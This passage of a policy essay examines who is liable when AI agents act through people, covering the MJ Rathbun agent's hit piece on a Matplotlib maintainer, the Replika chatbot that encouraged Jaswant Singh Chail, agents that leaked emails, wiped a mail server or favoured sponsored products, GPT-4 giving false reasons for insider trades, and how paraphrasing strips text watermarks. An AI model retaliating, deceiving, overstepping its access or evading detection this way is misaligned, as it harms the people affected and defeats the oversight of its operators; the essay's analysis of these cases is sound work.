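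This is hard to defend for taskers, who usually know less than anyone else involved. RentAHuman's listings had a field for the type of poster, but it read "human" for 300 of the 303, including all 99 that came through software. A courier could not have learned from it whether an agent was hiring, let alone what the agent planned. Krook compares AI developers to chemical companies, which are liable for leaks even when they are not at fault. A chemical company controls its plant and can raise its prices to cover the risk, but a tasker earning $25, the median price on the site, has no such control or pricing power.

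There is a case for putting pressure on taskers, because they may be the last people who could refuse. In the dice experiments described earlier, human helpers refused many requests to cheat that language models carried out, and that check could be lost if people had no reason to use it. But strict liability gives them little reason, because a courier who asks what is in the parcel and gets a believable lie would be as liable as one who never asked.

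Krook's paper also contains a milder idea, a duty on taskers to take reasonable care. If an agent asked someone to accept a huge transfer of money, that person would have to make inquiries first. This duty rewards the courier who asks questions, and it seems the better of the two rules. It would still need limits, because what counts as reasonable depends on what a tasker can find out.

The platform can find out more. Mehta and Deshkumar want it to disclose whether an agent posted a job, stop posters from closing jobs without paying or formally rejecting the applicants, and warn workers about risky types of work. They also tried seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one of them harmless. They wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules also depend on telltale wording, such as a request to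 move the conversation to WhatsApp, so rules like these would not stop an agent from hiring someone to rent a van.

### Recruits who are not paid

A chatbot can also influence what people do without offering them money. In the best-known criminal case, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had come to kill the Queen, and a court sentenced him in 2023. In the weeks before his arrest, he had talked at length with Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. Krook recounts that when Chail said he was an assassin, the chatbot replied "I'm impressed", and when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called that "very wise". It also assured him that he could do it.

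Krook reports that the judge considered this encouragement part of the reason for the crime. If a human friend had sent the same messages, Krook thinks, a court would probably have convicted the friend too, since English law requires very little encouragement. But a human accomplice must also intend to encourage the crime. The messages show only that the chatbot approved of what Chail told it, as companion chatbots often do. Chail was mentally ill and brought the plan to the chatbot himself. The chatbot encouraged him, which is serious, but these messages contain no sign that it recruited him.

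Adele Lopez described something closer to recruitment in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Lopez had collected public posts, many of them on Reddit, by people whose chatbots had taken on lasting and often mystical personas. These users published manifestos and appeals for AI rights that the chatbots had written. Some also shared prompts, unpaid and under their own accounts, that were meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

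These are observations, and the posts alone cannot establish that the personas want to spread. The word "parasitic" can give that impression because it suggests that the personas benefit at their users' expense. A chain letter spreads without wanting anything, because texts that include a request to pass them on tend to end up in more places. Some users may also have wanted a mission and steered the chatbot towards giving them one, without noticing how much they contributed.

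Full chat logs would help to separate these explanations by showing who first raised the idea of spreading the message. An experiment in which testers who express no interest in the subject talk to the same model for weeks would also help. Lopez's collection doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because people who kept such conversations to themselves would not appear in it. Whatever was or wasn't happening inside the chatbot, it had a real effect on users, who gave their time and their names to texts it wrote.

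### An open agent with a hidden operator

In the cases so far, a person is visible and the AI's part is harder to see. But in February 2026, an agent acted openly as an AI while the person running it stayed hidden.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. He turned down a small code change from an account called crabby-rathbun, run by an agent that went by MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

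In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts about the affair, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also reserved this task to help beginners learn, and had spent longer describing it than the fix would have taken him. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had read its post first. Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up, and had to withdraw it.

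For days nobody knew who was responsible. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* noted that there was no way to know whether the agent had acted by itself or was a human pretending to be an AI.

The operator then posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, and Shambaugh quoted from it. They called the project a social experiment. They had set up the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. They had switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went out. Their messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long. When it told them about comments on its code, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, they told it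 to be more professional and left it running for another six days.

The operator also released the file of instructions that shaped the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down", but also told it not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator said they did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

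Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had researched and written long posts faster than a person could, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, nobody has seen the full logs, and a person who had ordered the attack would have good reason to blame the machine. The operator's statement also contains the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not".

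The operator said they had effective control of the agent throughout. They could read its blog, give it orders and switch it off, and they told it to stop asking them. They resemble the trader who types "buy cheaply" and never opens the log, except that a broker knows who the trader is. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub became inactive. He had found some clues to the operator's identity but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

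## Who should be liable when the person in charge was only nominally in charge?

The operator behind MJ Rathbun could have stopped the agent at any time, but stayed anonymous. In many workplaces, by contrast, a known person approves what an AI system proposes but has little power to change it. If the system hurts somebody, the victim can easily find that person, who may have done little to cause the harm and may be unable to pay for it. The criminal rule on innocent agents spares people who did not know what they were helping with, but a civil court can make someone pay merely for being careless.

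Suppose an online clinic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. A pharmacist must approve each renewal, but has only half a minute to do it and sees only the agent's summary. The agent proposes renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has just started an antifungal that makes the blood thinner dangerously strong. The summary leaves out the antifungal, and the pharmacist approves the renewal. The patient has a brain bleed, which costs $2 million in care and lost earnings.

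### Five ways to assign the bill

| Who pays | What the patient must prove | Whom the rule deters | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist | The pharmacist was careless, and this caused the injury | The pharmacist, up to what they own | Hire a front with few assets |
| The clinic | A careless employee or a carelessly run service | The clinic, up to what it owns | Run the service through a nearly empty subsidiary |
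| The developer | The software was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The developer | Blame the clinic's settings or its reviewer |
| All of them jointly | A case against each party the patient wants to hold liable | Mostly the party with the most money | Shift the cost to a weaker party by contract |
| The AI system | A wrongful act by the system | Nobody, unless someone has to fund the system | Give the system no money |

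If only the pharmacist is liable, their best defence is that nobody could have spotted the problem in half a minute from that summary. If the court agrees, the patient gets nothing, and otherwise the patient gets no more than the pharmacist can pay. Either way, the clinic pays nothing, even though it set the time limit. Fear of a lawsuit might lead the pharmacist to reject more renewals, but without better information they would mostly be rejecting safe ones, and some patients would go without medicine they need.

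In practice the patient would sue the clinic. Under a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the pharmacist did nothing wrong, the doctrine does not help the patient, because the software is not an employee. The patient would have to show that the clinic itself was careless, for instance in allowing only half a minute per renewal. A legislature could remove the need to prove carelessness by making the clinic strictly liable for whatever its system does.

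A claim against the developer depends on whether the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer will probably cite the human front in its defence, since its instructions told clinics to have a professional check every renewal. That defence should fail if the developer could foresee that clinics would rush the check. It usually could, because saving staff time is a large part of what it was selling.

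Joint and several liability lets the patient collect the full $2 million from any liable party and leaves the parties to divide the cost among themselves. This protects the patient if one of them cannot pay its share. If the pharmacist has $50,000 and the clinic $300,000, a liable developer pays at least $1.65 million, even if the court thinks the clinic was mostly to blame. Developers would call that unfair, with some reason, but otherwise the patient would bear the shortfall.

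### A $5,000 precaution that nobody buys

Now suppose the clinic has a 1% chance each year of causing an injury like this. The expected harm is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. A separate program that compares each renewal with the patient's other prescriptions would cost $5,000 a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth having.

The pharmacist owns $50,000 and has no insurance. A court cannot collect more than that, so the pharmacist's expected payment is 1% of $50,000, or $500 a year. The program would reduce this to $250. A pharmacist who cares only about money would not spend $5,000 to save $250. Lawyers and economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, and the term also covers any company whose assets are small compared with the harm it can do.

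| What the liable party can pay | Expected payment per year | Saved by the program | Worth $5,000 to that party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (the pharmacist) | $500 | $250 | No |
| $300,000 (the clinic) | $3,000 | $1,500 | No |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | Breaks even |
| $2 million or more | $20,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

The program pays for itself only if the liable party can lose at least $1 million. But if patients win only half the cases they should, perhaps because they cannot get the agent's logs, even a rich clinic saves just $5,000 and has no financial reason to prefer the program.

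These sums leave out the pharmacist's licence, reputation and conscience, any of which could easily outweigh $250. But a pharmacist who badly wants the program may have no authority to install it, and probably cannot afford it on their own salary.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. Suppose the law requires $2 million of cover, and insurers charge the expected harm plus a quarter for their costs and profit. The premium is $25,000 a year without the program and $12,500 with it. Whoever pays the premium now has a reason to spend $5,000 on the program, since it saves $12,500. In return for the insurer's margin, which is $2,500 a year with the program, there is somebody who can pay for the harm.

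The insurance has to be compulsory, since nobody would choose to pay $12,500 to avoid an expected loss of a few hundred dollars. If the law required the pharmacist to buy it, no pharmacist would take the job without a matching raise, so the clinic would probably pay anyway. The insurer also has to be able to check that the program is running. If it charges everyone the same premium, the insured party has nothing at stake, and insurance removes even the pharmacist's $250 incentive to be careful.

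The other remedy is to make somebody further up the chain liable. If the developer serves 1,000 such clinics, it can expect ten injuries and $20 million of claims a year. It would then have good reason to build the same check into its software, which it could perhaps do for much less than $5,000 per clinic. It would also raise its prices to cover the remaining claims, about $10,000 per clinic. Careful clinics would then subsidise careless ones, because the developer may not know which clinics rush their pharmacists. It could demand more review time by contract and inspect the logs, but that costs money too. Some developers might leave the market, and patients who relied on a cheap renewal service would lose it.

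Moving liability up the chain also doesn't always reach somebody who can pay. Insurers can cover ten unrelated injuries a year without much trouble, but a bad software update could injure patients at a hundred clinics in the same week, at a cost of $200 million. That might bankrupt the developer, in which case the party at the top of the chain couldn't pay in full either.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

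Agency law already covers people who act through others, and it is tempting to apply it to AI agents because of the name. It deals with three parties: a principal who wants something done, an agent who agrees to do it under the principal's control, and a third party who deals with the agent. The principal is bound by contracts that the agent had authority to make. An agent who hides the principal's existence becomes personally bound, because the third party had nobody else to rely on.

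An agent's authority covers more than explicit orders. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of an assistant told to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although the post would have cost $75. That was a reasonable reading of the request, so the employer, as principal, has to pay. In return for this freedom, the agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and can lose pay or be sued for breaching those duties.

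Few lawyers think software can be an agent in this sense, since it cannot consent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, though some scholars would treat AI programs as "constructive agents". Kolt suggests one way to reconcile the two views, which is that the case for agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks almost the reverse, that agency stops being useful just when speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

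Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, use agency law to identify harms and look to software for ways to avoid them. An AI agent can affect the outside world only through other systems, and the owners of those systems decide what to accept. Suppose a historian forgets to set a price limit and her agent tries to buy a rare book that two pricing programs have bid up to $24 million. Her card company declines the payment. For smaller mistakes she may get an alert, and she can dispute the charge afterwards. These controls are in some ways stricter than the law is with a human agent, who can overspend first and face the consequences later.

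The argument works well for shopping, where banks have spent decades building defences against fraud. It works less well for the clinic, where the agent had a valid login and sent the renewal in the correct format, so the pharmacy's system had no basis for refusing it. Software controls can stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but this agent was permitted to send the dangerous renewal.

Desai and Riedl concede that technical limits do not solve disloyalty. An agent asked to find a record player for under $450 might buy one for $350 when an identical model costs $300 elsewhere, because its provider earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The user gets what they asked for and may never find out that they overpaid. Desai and Riedl want developers to train their models to be loyal, and they also want disclosure of whom an agent is acting for.

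Cheong, Hua and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026). A human agent normally takes instructions from one principal, but a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. In a study they cite, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

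Cheong and colleagues find the same trouble with punishment. Agency law keeps human agents loyal through their self-interest in protecting their income, reputation and freedom, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. The researchers also doubt that respondeat superior can make the provider pay instead, because courts decide whether an employee was acting within the job partly by looking at personal motives and failings such as drunkenness, which software doesn't have. This objection seems weaker than the others, because a court could ask whether the company had deployed the agent for that kind of task. The clinic's agent, for example, was deployed to renew prescriptions.

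The two papers agree that an AI agent is not a legal agent and that companies should answer for it. They differ mainly on how much existing controls can catch. For a declined card payment, Desai and Riedl have the better evidence. When a harmful action looks like ordinary work until somebody gets hurt, the failures that Cheong and colleagues collect are more relevant, and a court will have to decide who pays. An earlier version of their paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, concluded that the only plausible legal agent was the company providing the service, which was fully responsible for what its AI did. It also warned that providers use their terms of service to cap what users can recover.

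### Judging conduct instead of intentions

Whoever the defendant is, the court needs a standard for judging what went wrong. In the trading example, rules against manipulation failed because nobody had intended the false order. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that in such cases the law should stop looking for intentions and use objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

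They propose two ways of doing this. A court could presume that an AI program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, much as the law already does with people who injure others. Or it could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, as it does of a fiduciary managing a client's money, using an AI would not lower the standard.

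Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's state of mind mostly to protect their freedom. If an honest mistake about a politician could ruin a newspaper, the newspaper might print fewer true stories. A program has no freedom to protect, and fear of a lawsuit will not silence it. The people who use programs do have freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin largely keep the ordinary rules for them. Someone who publishes a model's false claims about a politician would still be judged on their own state of mind, but deliberately prompting for defamatory material, true or not, would count as malice.

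For the clinic, the most useful part of their argument is that replacing a human with an AI should not reduce the duty of care. If a human assistant had sent the pharmacist summaries that left out other drugs, the clinic would have to answer for it, and the patient should not be worse off because the clinic used software instead.

Nobody has settled what a reasonable AI agent would do. Cheong and colleagues point out that doctors and brokers have licensing exams, professional codes and a long record of court cases, whereas AI benchmarks only rank models. But a court can judge the clinic instead of the agent. Since the 1940s, American judges have used a test called the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Under this test, a clinic that declines to spend $5,000 to prevent $10,000 of expected harm is careless. The court would need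 figures for the risk, and the clinic will have them only if it has measured how often its agent and its reviewers make mistakes.

Objective standards are better suited to damages than to prison sentences. Courts can reasonably make a company pay for a risk it should have reduced, but convicting a person of fraud because a program behaved as if it intended to deceive would punish them for a state of mind they never had.

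### If the AI were a legal person

The law treats companies as persons, and it could in principle do the same for AI systems. The legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that once artificial agents have enough executive power, denying them legal personality achieves nothing. Legal personality might help most when nobody can find the human operator, as happened with MJ Rathbun. A victim could then sue the agent, though this would help only if the agent owned something.

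By itself, personhood makes the judgment-proof problem worse. An agent with no assets has an expected payment of zero, $500 less than the pharmacist's. A legislature could require every agent to hold $2 million or an insurance policy. That would compensate the patient, but the legislature could achieve the same by requiring the policy from the clinic, without making the software a person. A company might also try to limit its own liability to the agent's small fund. Desai and Riedl fear such a shield and consider it a reason not to think of software as a legal agent.

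The precedents are also less helpful than they look. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan reviews two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, among them the corporation, the Hindu idol and the river. These all act through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace", but an AI agent can act in practice without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human to answer for it. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more.

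In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion by separating three questions that the debate tends to conflate. Status concerns whether an AI has rights and moral standing. Attribution concerns whether a court may treat the AI's conduct as intentional, and to whom the court then attributes that conduct. A court can settle attribution without deciding status. Governance concerns liability rules and insurance. On this view, a court could attribute the dangerous renewal to the clinic or the developer and still treat the software as just software.

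That looks right for current systems. The older article *Machines Without Principals* leaves room for a different answer if machines become fully autonomous and are no longer anybody's instruments. Even then, somebody would have to fund the machine before a law could make it pay.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

The best-known ruling so far involved a much smaller sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the request.

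In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

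Desai and Riedl, among others, describe Air Canada as arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. That was the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to. The airline never explained its reasoning, and its argument would also have freed it from liability for its human staff.

*Moffatt* is an easy case. The false statement appeared on Air Canada's own website, nobody reviewed it before the customer saw it, and an employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. The tribunal found the airline negligent without having to ask how the chatbot worked or whether anyone had foreseen its answer. As Business Law Today notes, it was not a court decision, so it can serve other judges only as a sensible example.

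### California removes one excuse

California has since adopted a similar idea in Assembly Bill 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), anyone sued over harm from an AI system that they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The bill's author, Maggy Krell, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. The law creates no new duty to pay, and the injured patient still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability.

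AB 316 also expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The clinic could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, which may have much the same effect. It could also argue that the pharmacist should have caught the mistake.

### Europe makes software a product

The EU has gone further for physical injuries. Its new product liability directive came into force on 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, and older products stay under the 1985 rules.

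The directive from the Council of the European Union (2024) counts software as a product, so an AI developer can be liable without being at fault. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. In the clinic example, rules like these might raise the patients' success rate above one half, which would make the precaution worth buying for any developer that could pay the claims.

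Developers keep some defences. They are not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could become common for models whose behaviour surprises their developers. But developers cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later if it came from a software update under their control. When more than one company is liable, they are jointly and severally liable. If all of them are insolvent, member states may use compensation schemes to pay the victims, but they don't have to.

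The directive has two gaps that matter for human fronts. First, only people can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, or loss of private data. Moffatt's overpriced tickets, a wrongly refused loan and losses from a manipulated market would not qualify. Second, a business that merely uses an AI system is not normally liable under the directive. The clinic would be liable if it had built the agent, put its own brand on it or substantially modified it. Otherwise the patient has to bring a separate claim against the clinic under national law, and usually has to prove fault.

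In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, that would have helped with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It could have applied to deployers as well as developers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European patient therefore gets more help suing the company that made the agent than suing the company that gave the pharmacist half a minute.

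### One name on the file

Many proposals for governing AI would make a named person responsible for each system. The appeal is obvious after a case like MJ Rathbun's. Naming someone also helps with the problem of many hands, because a person who knows in advance that they will have to explain a failure has a reason to ask questions early. Britain's rules for senior managers in finance are based on this idea.

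The danger of naming a pharmacist as the responsible person is that a company may find it easier to treat a failure as the pharmacist's mistake. Observers may agree, much as Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a user who had barely asked for anything. The pharmacist's role would then be a formal version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

Whether naming a person clarifies anything seems to depend on what that person could have done beforehand. The pharmacist could not have bought the $5,000 program, allowed more time per renewal or switched the agent off, but the clinic's head of operations could probably have done all three. Naming that manager tells the patient and the regulator who made the relevant choices, not just which pharmacist clicked last.

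Separating the duty to explain from the duty to pay also helps. Few managers have $2 million either, so the company or its insurer should cover the damages. Under agency law, a principal has to reimburse an agent for legal costs that arise from acting within the agent's authority. By the same logic, the clinic should cover a pharmacist who reviewed renewals as it instructed. A pharmacist who ignored a clear warning on the screen would have a weaker claim to that protection.

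Employees would still have reason to be careful if the company always paid. The pharmacist could lose their job or licence for real carelessness, and a regulator can fine a manager personally, as it did after TSB's failed move to a new computer system. The more serious risk is that companies will give the title to a manager with no budget or power, creating a better-paid front. A regulator could test for that by asking what the manager has spent on safety in the past year and whether they have ever paused a system that was making money.

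## Can outsiders find out that an AI was behind a person's act?

A regulator can demand a company's files and ask what powers a named manager really had. Most people affected by a decision have far less information. If a recruiter signs a letter rejecting a job applicant, for example, the applicant might want to know whether an AI wrote the letter, whether an AI made the decision, and whether the recruiter had any real control over the decision.

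A text detector can help show whether an AI wrote a letter, but not whether an AI made the decision the letter reports. A recruiter might spend an hour on a job application, reject it and ask a chatbot for a polite letter. A good detector would flag that letter, although a person made the decision. If a scoring program rejected the applicant and the recruiter typed two lines of regret by hand without opening the file, the detector would find nothing.

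Most available tools examine text, so at best they show whether an AI wrote it. Evidence about decisions has mostly come from other sources, such as the chat logs Everett released, the court filings in the humanities case, and Cigna's internal documents and former doctors.

### How a text detector works

A text detector gives a passage a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are classifiers trained on many human and AI texts. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

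*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available AI-text detectors on academic papers that second-language writers had sent to an editing firm, where one of the researchers works. The papers used to measure false alarms dated from 2018 to 2022, so nearly every flag was a mistake. Four detectors that rely on simple measures of predictability flagged almost all these papers. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a more refined measure, flagged 25%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. After the firm's editors polished the English, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more papers and a classifier called MAGE flagged fewer.

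Some of these detectors evidently respond to style as well as origin. But the test included no papers known to be AI-written, so it doesn't show how much AI text the cautious detectors would miss. It also didn't compare second-language writers with native speakers. In an older study that did, by Liang and colleagues in 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays from an English test for non-native speakers, but very few essays by American schoolchildren.

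The best commercial detectors do much better. In a 2025 test by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, the detector Pangram made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages, but GPTZero missed around half of the AI texts that a rewriting tool had disguised.

### What a flag is worth

If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the chance that a flagged text was written by AI still depends on how common AI text is. The table shows this for 10,000 texts.

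| Share written by AI | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 810 of 900 | 91 of 9,100 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |

If *p* is the share of texts that an AI wrote, *s* the share of AI texts that a detector flags and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then the share of its flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When AI text is rare, a detector that wrongly flags even 1% of human texts can flag more human texts than AI texts.

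The false-alarm rate matters just as much. In the newspaper audit, Pangram wrongly flagged roughly 0.1% of old opinion pieces. At that rate, 90% of flags would be right even if only 1% of the texts came from an AI. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 25% of the second-language papers. At that rate, only 26% of flags would be right even if 9% of the texts came from an AI.

Several flags on the same writer are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than they would be if the detector's errors were independent. With independent errors and a 1% false-flag rate, someone who wrote 100 articles without AI would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag and almost no chance of ten. Ten are more likely in practice, because a detector may repeatedly flag a writer whose natural style resembles a model's.

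### Hiding a pattern in the words

An AI company can make its model's text easier to recognise with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) describes a well-known method that uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split changes at every step, and the model favours green tokens. To check for the watermark, someone who can recreate the lists counts the green tokens.

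Suppose the lists are equally long and the passage has 200 tokens. An unmarked text would contain about 100 green ones, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would contain 130 or more by chance. If a marked passage has 130 and someone replaces a quarter of its tokens at random, the pattern survives only where a token and the one before it are both unchanged, which is about 56% of the time. The expected count drops to 117, which about one unmarked passage in 100 would reach by chance.

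Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a gentler method, which doesn't change how strongly the model favours each word overall. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit a sentence, a random number normally settles the choice. Claude's watermark instead derives that number from a secret key and the few words before. It leaves little trace in short texts, computer code and plain statements of fact, because they offer few choices between words.

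OpenAI published test results for its own watermark in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, and detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

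A machine paraphrase takes seconds and damages a watermark more than editing by hand does. Tamim and Khan had a small language model reword texts marked by three methods. Of 200 paraphrases whose originals had a detectable mark, 199 no longer did. The researchers used an open-source toolkit, and its detectors had missed 70% to 83% of the marks even before the texts were changed, so the companies' own systems may well do better. But *VOW* (2026) reports that none of the watermarks it tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Watermarks survive word changes better when the pattern is tied to meaning instead of exact words. After a program had replaced words in the text, the method in *PASA* (2026) still caught 93% of marked passages, compared with 74% for the green-list method.

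Watermarks should be fairer than style-based detectors to people writing in a second language, because plain English matches a watermark's secret key only by chance. The United Nations University also considers false alarms on human writing less likely than people might expect. But their likelihood depends on the implementation. Tamim and Khan's version of SynthID, a Google watermark, wrongly flagged 10 of 184 human texts that a model had paraphrased.

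Even a correct match shows only that a particular company's model was probably involved. Anthropic concedes that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A missing mark shows even less, since the text may come from another company's model or from a downloadable model run with the watermark switched off.

### The EU's marking rules

Companies are adding watermarks now because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and a grace period for older ones ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Text that an editor has reviewed is exempt from the visible label on news articles, but not from the hidden mark.

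The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Kalina Bontcheva, Anja Bechmann and four other experts drafted. Companies that do not sign it must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed at least one of the code's two sections by 18 November.

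| Output | Required marking | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs | Signed metadata and a watermark | Usually the public |
| Plain text over 200 tokens | A watermark | Providers may limit access to verified experts |
| Very short plain text | None | Nobody |

Signed metadata is a note in a file that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, has nowhere to carry such a note, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Bontcheva as saying that watermarks reduce quality only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

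Many rejection letters are that short. If the recruiter pasted one written entirely by a chatbot into an email, it would probably carry no mark. The applicant might also be unable to check a longer letter, because the Code guarantees access only to experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. It allows this restriction only until more reliable detectors exist.

Its drafters thought detectors that work without a mark were not mature enough to satisfy the law, and they made it optional for providers to log what their systems produce. Garina points out that marking has no widely accepted benchmarks either, so companies will at first judge their methods with their own tests.

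### Who or what made the choice?

To find out who rejected the applicant, an investigator needs evidence that predates the letter. An AI agent may keep a log explaining its steps, but the model that made the choice also writes the explanation. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that a model's critique of its own output therefore cannot serve as independent evidence. Neither can its stated reasons, since a model can misstate them, as GPT-4 did when it gave false explanations for its insider trades.

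The systems that an agent has to use can provide a better log. Recruitment software can record that the agent opened a file at 9:02 and returned a score of 41 at 9:03, and the mail server can record when the letter went out. The agent cannot alter these entries if it has no access to where they are stored. A manager might still alter them, so each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and an outside party can keep copies of the fingerprints to detect later deletions. From December 2027, the AI Act will require hiring systems to log events automatically and employers to keep the logs for at least six months.

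Outsiders who deal with an agent directly cannot see these logs. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running agent an identifier, and in later work they described ways to tie an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. For example, a registrar could check who runs an agent and give the agent a cryptographic key. The agent would sign its messages with the key, and recipients would verify the signature. Anyone harmed could report the identifier to the registrar, who would know whom to contact.

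"Know your agent" checks, named after banks' duty to know their customers, apply the same idea before a deal goes through. In October 2025, Visa published a protocol that lets online shops verify an agent's signature and so distinguish agents Visa has vetted from other bots. In its guidelines, the EU already expects agents to disclose whom they act for, and a signature would make that disclosure harder to fake.

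With an identifier, Scott Shambaugh could have traced the operator of MJ Rathbun, and couriers on RentAHuman would have known whether software was hiring them. But an identifier does little to reveal an AI behind a human front. If a recruiter copies an agent's decision into her own email, the email doesn't carry the identifier. The person listed in the register may also be a front, much like a nominee director.

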